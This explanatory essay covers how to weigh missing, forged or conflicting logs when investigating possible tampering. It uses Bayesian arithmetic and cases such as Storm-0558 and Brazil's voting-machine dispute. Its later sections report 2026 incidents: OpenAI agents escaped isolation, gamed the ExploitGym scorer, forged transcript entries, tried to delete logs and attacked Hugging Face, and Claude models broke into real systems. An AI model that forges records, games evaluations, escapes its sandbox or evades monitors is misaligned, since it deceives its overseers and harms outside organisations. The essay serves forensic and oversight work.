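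Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and later chief justice of the United States, reasoned like this in February 1942, as General DeWitt had done shortly before. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, he told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He said it convinced him, perhaps more than any other factor, that the enemy had timed its sabotage for a later date. Scattered sabotage, he explained, would have alerted the authorities and ruined any larger plan.

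The explanation makes some sense, so it is worth testing with numbers. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance that a secret plan existed, that a plan would have kept things quiet 99 per cent of the time, and that things would have been quiet 95 per cent of the time without one, because a few people might act alone. Two months of quiet then raise the estimate that a plan existed from 5 per cent to 5.2 per cent. By the same reasoning, a small act of sabotage would have lowered it from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, so Warren ought to have found one reassuring, though he would probably not have told the committee so.

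### Searches that find nothing

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people who suspect a cover-up often repeat, is false if taken literally. Strevens (2008) accepts the argument in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober. Their example is an expedition that looks for a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. If finding one would support the idea that the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must count against it, at least a little. Strevens calls this the risk principle: an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could also disconfirm it. Sober rescues the slogan by reading it to mean that absence of evidence is usually only very weak evidence of absence.

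Strevens reads this differently. Scientists can agree that an empty search is evidence against the animal's existence and still disagree about how strong that evidence is. The chance of missing a fossil depends on where the animals lived, how their remains fossilized and where the expedition dug, and each scientist will assign these different probabilities. Strevens says that unless scientists agree on the strength of the evidence, nobody can choose between concluding that the animal never existed and concluding that people have not looked nearly hard enough.

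Unlike the fossil hunters, the utility's engineers can measure how often the pump controllers fail to record a command. They can send 150 harmless test commands and count how many appear in the controllers' list. If all 150 do, the true failure rate is probably below 2 per cent (when no trial fails, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials). This measures only ordinary failures. Finding out whether the agent could tamper with the list needs a separate test.

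Finding the fossil is much less open to dispute, because the fossil could not exist without the animal. A record of the agent's account clearing the log would be similarly hard to explain away. The entry could conceivably be spoofed, but there would be little left to argue about if a second machine had recorded the same command. An investigator with only one day should probably look for such a record before refining the estimate of how often innocent gaps occur.

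Strevens also does not count an expedition that has not yet returned, or one whose truck broke down on the way, as a search that found nothing. Likewise, "We found no sign of tampering" means little if the examiners could not open half of the files, so they should say what they searched and what they couldn't.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that researchers in fields such as palaeogeology seldom expect to find evidence, yet still reason from its absence. He thinks they are right to, because the absence gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. His point fits a badly kept log quite well. A gap there hardly changes the probability of an erasure, but it gives the engineers a reason to check the disk, the settings and the program that writes the entries.

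### Retreating to the perfect forger

When the controllers' list turned out clean, the official said that the agent must have forged it. We can assess this reply by splitting the original 5 per cent into two parts. We assign 4 per cent to an ordinary wipe, in which the agent deleted entries from its own log but could not touch the controllers. We assign the other 1 per cent to a perfect forger, an agent that could leave every record exactly as it would be if the agent had done nothing wrong. We leave the gap out of the calculation for now.

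Suppose that the controllers' list is clean in 2 per cent of ordinary wipes, because the controllers failed to record the stop command. It is clean in 99 per cent of innocent cases and in every perfect forgery. Of 10,000 failures, 400 are ordinary wipes, 100 are perfect forgeries and 9,500 are innocent. The list is clean in 8 of the wipes, all 100 forgeries and 9,405 of the innocent cases. The claim is therefore true in 108 of the 9,513 cases with a clean list, or about 1.1 per cent.

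The probability of a perfect forgery has barely risen, from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. The probability of an ordinary wipe, which made up most of the claim, has fallen from 4 per cent to less than a tenth of 1 per cent. The official can truthfully say that the clean list doesn't rule out a forger, but the list has cut the claim's probability by more than three-quarters.

An official who began by pointing to the gap has less use for the perfect forger than one who began with no evidence. If every ordinary wipe leaves a gap and no perfect forgery does, the agent leaves one in 80 per cent of true cases, as in the first example. The cases with a gap are then 400 ordinary wipes and 1,900 innocent cases, with no forgeries. A clean controllers' list leaves 8 wipes and 1,881 innocent cases, so the probability that the claim is true falls to about 0.4 per cent. This assumes that whatever interrupted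 the log did not affect the controllers, which the engineers would have to check.

The result depends on how one divides the 5 per cent. As Strevens points out, a hypothesis seldom predicts anything without further assumptions, so its overall prediction is an average of its predictions under each assumption, weighted by how plausible each assumption is. Someone who had put 4 per cent on the perfect forger and 1 per cent on the ordinary wipe would drop only from 5 to about 4.1 per cent after the clean list.

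That person has protected the claim only by making the records irrelevant to it. A perfect forger leaves the same records as an innocent agent, so no record could have raised the estimate either. The whole 4 per cent would have to rest on something else, such as a demonstration that the same model with the same permissions can alter a controller's memory without leaving a trace. The failed attempts in OpenAI's internal tests don't particularly support the idea of a perfect forger.

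### Where the numbers can mislead

The most obvious weakness is the 5 per cent prior. Nobody knows how often AI agents cause a failure and erase the evidence, so it could as easily have been 1 or 20 per cent. The figures below show how much the choice of prior matters in the same illustrative case.

| Probability before anyone opens the log | After a gap in a poorly kept log (ratio 4) | After a gap in a well-kept log (ratio 80) | After finding a poorly kept log intact (ratio 0.25) |
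|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 45% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 17% | 81% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 99% | 20% |

People whose priors are far apart remain far apart after a gap in a poorly kept log. A gap in a well-kept log brings them closer, though someone who starts at 1 per cent still reaches only 45 per cent. Strevens notes that many statisticians distrust Bayesian methods because the same evidence can leave two scientists with different conclusions. One answer is to divide the work between examiners and decision-makers. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) describes a framework in which the prior belongs to the person making the decision and is based on what they knew apart from the new evidence. Examiners can then report the ratio and the counts behind it, and a judge or governor can try several priors, as the table does. How high the probability must be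 before anyone acts is a separate decision.

The words "apart from the new evidence" are there to prevent double counting. If the official sets the prior at 20 per cent because the log has a gap, then multiplies the odds by 4 for the same reason, the official reaches 50 per cent by counting one gap twice. This is an easy mistake to make when someone first hears of an incident and its missing log at the same time.

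Treating records that fail together as independent causes a similar error. The agent's log, the firm's error log and its performance monitor might all stop at 02:10. If each gap had a ratio of 4 and the three were independent, the combined ratio would be 64, and the probability of the claim would rise from 5 to 77 per cent. But if all three programs write to the same disk and the disk filled up, one fault explains all three gaps, and the combined ratio may still be close to 4. The firm can make the same mistake in its own favour by offering three clean reports that all come from a single log. For cases with several pieces of evidence, some forensic scientists recommend Bayesian networks. These diagrams show which findings depend on which causes, so that a shared cause counts only once, and even a rough sketch of one would show the shared disk.

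The ratio also depends on how the gap is described. Suppose the agent works an eight-hour shift, and on one night in five its log innocently loses 40 minutes at some random time. On any given night, the chance of an innocent gap that includes 02:25 is about 1 in 60. If "gap" means a gap that covers the failure, the ratio is 48 instead of 4, and the probability of the claim rises to about 72 per cent. But a dip in the power supply might stop both the pumps and the log. Gaps and failures would then often coincide for innocent reasons, and the ratio would fall. The 20 per cent in the first example makes sense only if something like this is common. The hours in the written statement fix what counts as a gap before anyone calculates the ratio.

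Conditions that people add after seeing the evidence are harder to handle, because some of them are true and nobody thinks of every possibility on the first morning. If the official proposes on the fourth day that the agent used the manufacturer's maintenance connection, the probability of that version has to come out of the original 5 per cent, since it is one way for the original claim to be true. That version also has to be tested against the evidence already collected, including the fact that such a capable agent left a gap. The same goes for the firm if it first mentions a full disk after learning when the gap began. A full disk would make the gap certain, but the firm also has to show that a disk was likely to fill up at 02:10 that night, which the server's earlier measurements of free space can test.

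## Ruling out ordinary causes of missing or conflicting records

An investigator can test most of the innocent reasons for a gap one at a time. In the utility case, the state's examiners found that the disk was full. A full disk explains why the log stopped at 02:10 but not why it started again at 02:50. If the server runs a clean-up program at 02:50 every night, the explanation is complete. If nothing freed space, the disk probably wasn't the cause. An ordinary cause has to account for when the gap began, when it ended, and which kinds of entry are missing.

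Before testing anything, the firm and the utility should turn off automatic deletion of old records, because some of the records they need may be deleted within hours. The first checks below require little more than looking at the settings. The check for deletion by a person comes last because it requires questioning people, and because the traces a person leaves look most like those an AI agent would leave.

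| Possible cause | Sign it leaves | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switched the logging on | The same kind of event is missing on other nights too | The log's settings and the date they last changed |
| The retention period ran out | Everything before a certain date is gone, and that date moves forward each day | The retention period for that log |
| The logging program dropped entries under load | Entries from many programs are missing during a busy period | The program's count of discarded entries |
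| Two clocks disagree | Events that appear in both records differ by the same amount all night | Matching events from earlier that evening |
| A restart lost the latest entries | Start-up messages come straight after the gap | The machine's list of start times |
| An export stopped early | The copy ends in mid-entry or at a round number of entries | A new export of the missing hours only |
| A search missed the records | The number of records searched is lower than the number that exist | A test search for a record known to exist |
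| Somebody redacted the copy | The released copy has a gap that the original lacks | Access to the original for an agreed examiner |
| A person deleted entries | Someone logged in and changed the file | Login records and the time of the last change |

### Logging that was off and logs that expired

If the pump agent's log has never contained a certain kind of event, the absence of such events on the night of the failure is not evidence that they were erased. A change of settings is harder to notice because the records simply stop on some date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had such a gap for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, on the platforms where contractors converse with the models to help train them, a setting meant for internal use turned off the filters that stop models from helping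 with biological weapons. It also turned off logging of anything the filters would have flagged. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It used a Claude model to read everything the contractors and staff had typed in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This account relies on Anthropic's own report, but it shows why an investigator who finds an empty log should check whether another system recorded the same events for a different purpose.

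Expired logs are common. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, found retention problems twice as often as a year earlier in the attacks Sophos investigated. This was mainly because firewalls, devices that filter traffic at the edge of a network, by default kept their logs for only seven days and sometimes only 24 hours. If the utility's firewall keeps logs for 24 hours, its record of the failure will be gone by the following night. The official could then truthfully announce that a second log had disappeared, although it had expired normally.

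### The stolen Microsoft key

In June 2023 the U.S. State Department noticed that intruders were reading its email. Microsoft, which ran the email service, traced the intrusion to a group in China that it calls Storm-0558. The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys, a secret code that proves a login is genuine, and was using it to forge logins. The group broke into the accounts of 22 organisations and 503 individuals. Microsoft then had to explain how the group had obtained the key.

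Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) proposed an explanation for the theft of a Microsoft key. According to the report, a system that used the key crashed in April 2021, and the crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory, wrongly included the key. Engineers then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the intruders reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft wrote that because of its retention policies it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft, but that this was the most probable way it had happened.

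The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a U.S. government panel that examined major cyber incidents, found that Microsoft had no evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump. Microsoft had only theorised that such a leak was technically possible, although most readers of its explanation would have assumed that the expired logs, if kept, would have shown the theft. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that its statements were inaccurate, but it did not correct them publicly until 12 March 2024. Its leading hypothesis in the correction was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure system and that the intruders had reached it through the engineer's account.

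Nobody could prove a theft in 2021 because the logs had expired. The missing logs did not support one account of the theft over another, though Microsoft's wording made it easy to think they did. Microsoft could look for the crash dump, but it never found one containing the key. The software firm in the utility case could make the same mistake by blaming a full disk and then saying that the disk measurements have expired.

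Microsoft's investigation was otherwise thorough. According to the CSRB, Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. It gave each hypothesis to a team, which had to try to prove how the theft had occurred, that it could no longer occur that way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. The work was still under way nine months after the discovery. Microsoft could have reported in September that the cause was undetermined, and it would have had nothing to correct.

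Limited log retention also made the start of the intrusion uncertain. Microsoft dated it to 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept such logs for 30 days and the State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June. When the first recorded event falls close to the start of the surviving log, an investigator should say that the activity began no later than the date of that event.

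### Entries lost under load and at restarts

A busy machine can produce events faster than its logging program can store them. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, measured how much four logging systems lose in this situation. They ran each of seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server, 30 times at the heaviest load they used.

| System | Designed to reveal tampering? | Log data lost, lowest and highest of the seven tests |
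|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with tamper detection added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2% |

QuickLog2, a system designed to reveal tampering, lost at least 90 per cent of its entries in every test but one. It extends Auditd, the standard Linux audit program, which discards entries when it cannot keep up. Such a system can therefore lose most of its entries without any tampering.

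Nitro is the researchers' own system, and they measured losses only in the stress tests because ordinary applications put much less load on a machine. The figures show how bad losses can get, not how often they happen. A pump agent that sends a few commands an hour would produce far less load than those tests. But the software firm's server might run a large backup at 02:00, in which case its activity figures for that night should show it. If they do, the engineers have explained the gap, though they may still want to know who scheduled the backup.

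Overload also complicates the check on entry numbers. Missing numbers suggest deletion if the program numbers each entry as it stores it, but an overload also leaves missing numbers if the program numbers events as they arrive and then fails to store some of them. The engineers need to find out which method the program uses. Linux's audit system counts the entries it has lost, and the engineers should read that count before anyone restarts the machine, because a restart resets it to zero. Some programs also leave entries out on purpose. Zhao and colleagues built a version of Nitro that skips an event if it repeats an earlier one within about a second.

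Restarts usually explain only short gaps. A logging program holds new entries in memory for a moment before storing them, and a sudden crash destroys those entries. With Nitro's settings, the loss would be little more than a second. Other programs hold entries longer, but a 40-minute loss would be surprising. If the server itself was down from 02:10 to 02:50, no program on it should have logged anything during that time, and start-up messages should follow the gap. Overload and restarts can also occur together, since machines running QuickLog2 often crashed during the mail-server test.

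### Clocks, keys and a repeated number

In the utility case, a slow billing clock could explain why the billing and network records disagree by eight minutes. The engineers can test this by comparing the two records for calls from earlier that evening. If the billing system put all of those calls about eight minutes before the matching network traffic, its clock was running behind. If the records agree until midnight and disagree only around the failure, the engineers need another explanation. A difference of exactly one hour usually comes from time zones or summer time.

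Logs from the same software can also differ because operators did different things. After Brazil's presidential election of October 2022, a document known as the Argentine Report claimed that the voting machines must have been running at least two different programs, because the order of lines in their logs varied. Engineers at the University of São Paulo (USP) had several machines and the source code under an agreement with the electoral court. USP's *Missão de Observação Eleitoral 2022* (2023) explains that one of the lines appears or not depending on whether the operator presses "confirm" or "correct" while setting up the machine. The engineers produced both versions of the log with the same software.

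A more serious dispute about the same election came in November, after Jair Bolsonaro had lost the run-off to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked the court to annul the run-off votes from every machine older than the 2020 model, which covered 279,383 machines, nearly 60 per cent of the total. Each line of a voting machine's log has a field for that machine's identification code, but on the older models the field always contained the same number, 67305985. According to the Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco, Carlos Rocha, whose company had audited the machines for the party, argued that it was impossible to connect a log to the physical machine that had produced it, and that this cast doubt on the machine's data.

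The party was right about the number. Engineers at USP confirmed the fault but found that it affected only the logs, not the files that contain the votes. They also found that the party's conclusion did not follow, because there was another way to identify each machine. The electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), explained how in its *Resposta Técnica ao Requerimento do Partido Liberal* (2022). Before the election, officials load the software onto each machine in a public ceremony. The machine then generates a "load code" from its internal number, its polling section, the date and time, the data it received and a random number. This code appears in the log and in the machine's published vote tally, which also gives the machine's internal number. Anyone can download the log, read the load code, find it in the tally and see which machine produced both.

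There were other ways to check. Before the vote, the court published a table of the load codes to expect in each section. Each machine also signs its files with its own digital key, and each line of the log carries a code computed partly from the line before, which is meant to expose later changes.

Alexandre de Moraes, the court's president, rejected the petition on 23 November 2022. According to the TSE, the party had refused to extend its petition to the first round, which had used the same machines, and had offered no sign that any machine had malfunctioned. In its defence, the party had asked the court to examine the run-off first and, if it found a fault, apply the consequences to both rounds (TSE, 2022). Moraes fined the party almost 23 million reais (several million dollars) for litigating in bad faith, and the full court unanimously upheld the fine in December, Melo reported for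 the news agency Agência Brasil.

The ruling alone would not settle the technical question for a sceptic, because the court organised the election, held the machines and judged the complaint about them, and the USP engineers depended on it for access. The files the court had published are better evidence, because a supporter of the party could use them to match a log to its machine without trusting the court's explanation. The software firm's answer in the utility case would be much stronger if the state's examiners could check it in the same way.

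### Records that exist but did not turn up

Sometimes the records are intact but the person looking for them has an incomplete copy. An engineer may export the agent's log with a tool that stops after 100,000 entries, or a long transfer may break off halfway. Exporting only the missing hours again usually shows within minutes whether this happened. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also found portions of transcripts missing, so it helps to ask early how the copy was made.

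Searches can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and published its findings on 30 July.

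In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs that also had internet access and that its search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic (2026) says it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

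The January transcript had been there all along. If the owner of the system that the model broke into had come forward before Anthropic found the transcript, the missing incident would have looked like a cover-up by the company or the model. Anthropic's own assessment is that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding known cases again is a sensible test, but four cases are too few to show much, because a search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. A stronger test would be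 for someone outside the search team to hide several dozen known examples among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

A search can also miss evidence if it relies on the model's own explanation. Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in models' written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the most serious of the incidents. The records of that incident were complete, but the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A search for commands and network addresses is less prone to this error.

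Redactions are easier to recognise if they are marked. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 left out one incident. Anthropic had asked a Claude model to review the draft, and the model judged the incident to be among the most informative about how the company's models behave, according to The Next Web. The model also thought that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. An outsider who finds such a gap should ask who holds the full text, why they removed part of it, and whether an examiner bound to secrecy can read it. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts from its July incidents to protect the organisations that the models had broken into.

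### Deletion by a person

If none of these causes fits, somebody or something probably removed the entries. A technician who finds a full disk the morning after the failure may delete old files to get the system running again and destroy the evidence by accident. This usually deletes far more than the 40 minutes of records in dispute, while someone hiding a mistake would probably remove less. The time of the file's last change can also help show who made it. If the file last changed at 07:15 and the firm had shut the agent down at 06:00, the agent did not make that change.

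Deliberate deletion is common in break-ins. Sophos (2023) reported that logs were missing in nearly 42 per cent of the attacks it investigated from January 2022 to mid-2023, and that criminals had disabled or wiped the logs in 82 per cent of those cases. The intruder therefore caused the gap in about 34 of every 100 attacks, and in about 8 more Sophos did not attribute the gap to the intruder.

Sophos's latest report covers 661 cases up to October 2025, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Missing logs were the second most common of its miscellaneous findings, which means they occurred in between 29 and 59 per cent of cases. The report does not give the share that intruders caused. Sophos describes general unavailability as "still" the leading cause of missing logs, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 82 per cent. The two reports may define a missing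 log differently, and the later one includes many customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring. Anyone who quotes the 82 per cent figure should at least give its date.

The official also cannot use the figure to estimate how likely a missing log is to mean a cover-up, because Sophos counted only organisations that had been attacked. Suppose 100 companies out of 10,000 are attacked. At the 2023 rates, 42 of the 100 have missing logs, 34 of them because of intruders. If a fifth of the other 9,900 companies also have gaps in their logs, that adds 1,980, and intruders caused fewer than 2 per cent of all the gaps. The one-fifth is invented, and Sophos's cases cannot be used to estimate the real share because all of them involve organisations that were attacked. The criminals in those cases were also people breaking in from outside, not AI agents that a company had installed itself.

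The best source for the innocent rate is the software firm's own log from ordinary nights, if enough of it survives. If the firm keeps only 30 days and none of those nights has a gap, the innocent rate could still be as high as 10 per cent a night, by the rule used earlier for the controllers' test commands. A year of logs with no gaps would bring that limit below 1 per cent.

An entry showing that the technician's account cleared the log may not identify the person or program using the account. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (2026) describes the January incident that Anthropic's search had missed, in which the Claude model found a password on another organisation's machine and used it to get administrator rights. The engineers would need to know where the login came from and whether the technician was at work that night.

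## Comparing records from inside and outside the system: the incidents of 2026

When no ordinary cause explains a gap, an investigator can compare the disputed record with one that the suspect did not write. In the utility case, the investigator would compare the agent's log with the pump controllers' list. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, three researchers made the same kind of comparison with more than a million entries. They found that some agents had forged parts of their own records. They saw no agent succeed in deleting a record afterwards, but they could not rule it out.

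Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who came from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives some of the best figures available on how often AI agents tamper with their logs, and lists many reasons to treat those figures carefully.

### A check that did not exist

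In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can break into software. Each agent had to get in through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Many of the tasks could not be solved that way, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found one another through a shared store of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce any task's flag without breaking in.

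The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Much of the activity on the board then went into making transcripts look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort, because the agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's scorer made no such check. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, which summarises OpenAI's own report, this work did not improve the agents' scores.

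At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Whenever the researchers saw an agent's reasoning about tampering, its aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. An official could therefore correctly say that these agents forged records, but saying they did it to hide the attack from investigators would add a motive that the researchers did not find. The false entries still matter to anyone relying on the record, because they mislead human readers just as well.

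### Matching messages to their authors

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning as the models had written it, and a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of larger files. The researchers pieced together about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, with probably a few thousand more that they could not classify.

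OpenAI supplied both sets of records, but they came from different systems. To remove every sign of a message, an agent would have had to change the message board, its own transcript and the transcripts of all the agents that had read the message.

The researchers drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90 per cent of what the agents had done there.

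The sample was also a check on whether OpenAI had withheld transcripts. If the company had held back those of some busy agents, the agents' messages would have stayed on the board without matching transcripts. The first set was far from complete, with only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers noted the limits of the data in their early drafts. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

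Checking each message on the board against the transcripts can reveal a missing transcript but not a missing message. To look for deleted messages, one would list the messages that agents sent according to their transcripts and look for each on the board. A message that is in its author's transcript but not on the board might have been deleted, and the case would be much stronger if another agent's transcript showed that agent reading it. The utility's engineers should likewise compare their two records in both directions. Commands that appear only in the agent's log suggest a fault in the controllers, while commands that appear only in the controllers' list suggest a fault or an erasure in the log.

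### Forged entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained spoofed entries, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead, and the agent noted in its reasoning that the spoof had worked. All the forgeries the researchers found were small tests like this one and easy to spot.

Two things made the forgeries easier to find. An agent had to prepare each forgery, and its preparations appeared in the same transcript. The agents also showed no interest in altering their recorded reasoning, so an investigator could read their comments on the forgeries. One agent doubted that anybody logged its reasoning. This advantage might not last if later agents know that their reasoning is on record.

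The researchers looked for subtler forgeries and for agents that had forged many entries to achieve something, but found neither. They point out that a better forgery would be harder to detect, so 96 is a minimum. To detect a good forgery, an investigator would probably need a record from another machine.

The state official cannot use 7 per cent as the prior probability that the pump agent forged its log. The figure is a share of transcripts, each often millions of words or word fragments long, and not a share of entries. It also comes from agents that had found the message board, where others were handing out the tools for forging. OpenAI had started at least 20,000 agents, and if none of the rest forged anything, the share would be below half a per cent. Most of the agents were also instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and described as highly persistent,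 and many were working on impossible tasks while expecting a scorer to read their transcripts. None of these conditions applies to a pump agent on an ordinary night.

### Looking for deletions

Many agents wanted to remove evidence of what they had already done, which spoofing could not do. They had seen a flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Some tried to delete the log files in their own working environment, although other agents had correctly reasoned that OpenAI's real record was somewhere else. OpenAI's record survived, and the researchers could read about the attempts in it. Agents also sometimes tried to edit or delete messages on the board, but the researchers saw none succeed.

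They thought deletions or edits were unlikely to have materially changed the board, but could not rule it out. They also could not rule out that an agent had changed or deleted its transcript afterward.

There is a good argument that a perfect deletion is unlikely. An agent that could delete a record perfectly would probably have done it badly first. It might have removed one copy and missed another, or left replies to a message that no longer existed. Forgery developed this way, as agents posted increasingly effective methods on the board and others tried them, and the researchers could follow the whole process in the transcripts. They found no similar series of partly successful deletions, although many agents had a reason to attempt one. Because the same search found the early stages of forgery, not finding early stages of deletion is evidence against a deletion, with a likelihood ratio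 below 1.

The argument assumes, though, that agents get better at deletion step by step. Late in the period the researchers studied, agents obtained administrator access to the package store, where the board was kept. An account with full rights over a system may be able to delete an entry without any clumsy attempts first.

The transcripts end on 13 July, but OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and the copy contains entries up to 19 July. ITWeb reports that after Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, they turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure and continued until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert and the company began to shut them down. So for almost a week, agents may have had full rights over the board while the researchers had no transcripts. If an agent deleted a 10 July message on 16 July, the sender's transcript should still contain it, and checking the transcripts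 against the board could reveal the deletion. But if an agent wrote and deleted a message after 13 July, neither set of records would show it.

A deletion could also have removed the evidence of its own early failures. Removing all of it would have been hard, because the failures and other agents' discussion of them would have been spread over many transcripts. The records cannot rule out a deletion that complete, but they do not make it more probable either.

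The researchers' conclusion is much firmer for the days up to 13 July than for the week before OpenAI copied the board. A copy of the board stored out of the agents' reach would have settled the question for both periods.

The researchers found that most of the transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity, at least partly because the sealed environments in which the agents ran sometimes restarted and lost recent records. Some of these losses may not have been accidental, because some agents wanted their records lost, but the researchers saw no evidence that any agent had caused such a loss by 13 July.

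Many agents also stopped early on 12 July, and the researchers do not know why. Two batches that had started at different times stopped together, which suggests a shared cause. An alarmed reader could easily describe this as hundreds of agents vanishing at once. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They gave no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing available, so the researchers had to estimate them. A 40-minute gap like the one in the pump agent's log would not have stood out in these transcripts.

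### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and received it several times. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers either. The agreed scope excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

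The dates exclude the week in which a deletion was hardest to rule out, although OpenAI had itself described the later events at the Black Hat security conference. The redactions seem less worrying. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction.

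The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also say they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Because they disclosed this themselves, readers can allow for it, which would be much harder if someone else had revealed it later.

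A bigger weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading, because nobody could read 1,300 such transcripts in six days. The agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and the researchers could not rule out that they had lied. A person can open any of the 96 transcripts and confirm that it contains a forged entry. The researchers also reported finding no subtle forgeries, but the agents may have missed some. The researchers could have tested how well the agents detected forgeries by hiding known ones among the transcripts beforehand.

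### Records that OpenAI did not hold

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face says that its own monitoring detected the intrusion and that it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. It did not yet know whose agent was responsible, and neither did OpenAI, which had the transcripts. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help in cancelling some stolen credentials. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. For a week, OpenAI had held an undeleted record of the attack, but nobody there had connected it with the intrusion at Hugging Face.

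Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its count of about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. The company recovered these from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Those logs would be weak evidence alone, because the agents had full control of that machine. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face also drew on its own logs.

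The SC Media article, which a security company sponsored, adds a record that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had made. The company's monitoring found two public storage areas that the agents were using, and the company retrieved 510 of the 544 files listed there. The files were uploaded between 17:01 on 11 July and 01:38 the next morning, a period of under nine hours in an attack that lasted about 108. Wijk and colleagues used the transcripts and the board to date the agents' first success in running their own code on Hugging Face's servers to the afternoon of 11 July. The records agree on the busiest part of the attack, and an agent would have had to tamper with systems in several organisations to fake that agreement. The 34 files that the company did not retrieve are not proof of deletion by themselves, since a failed download could look the same from outside.

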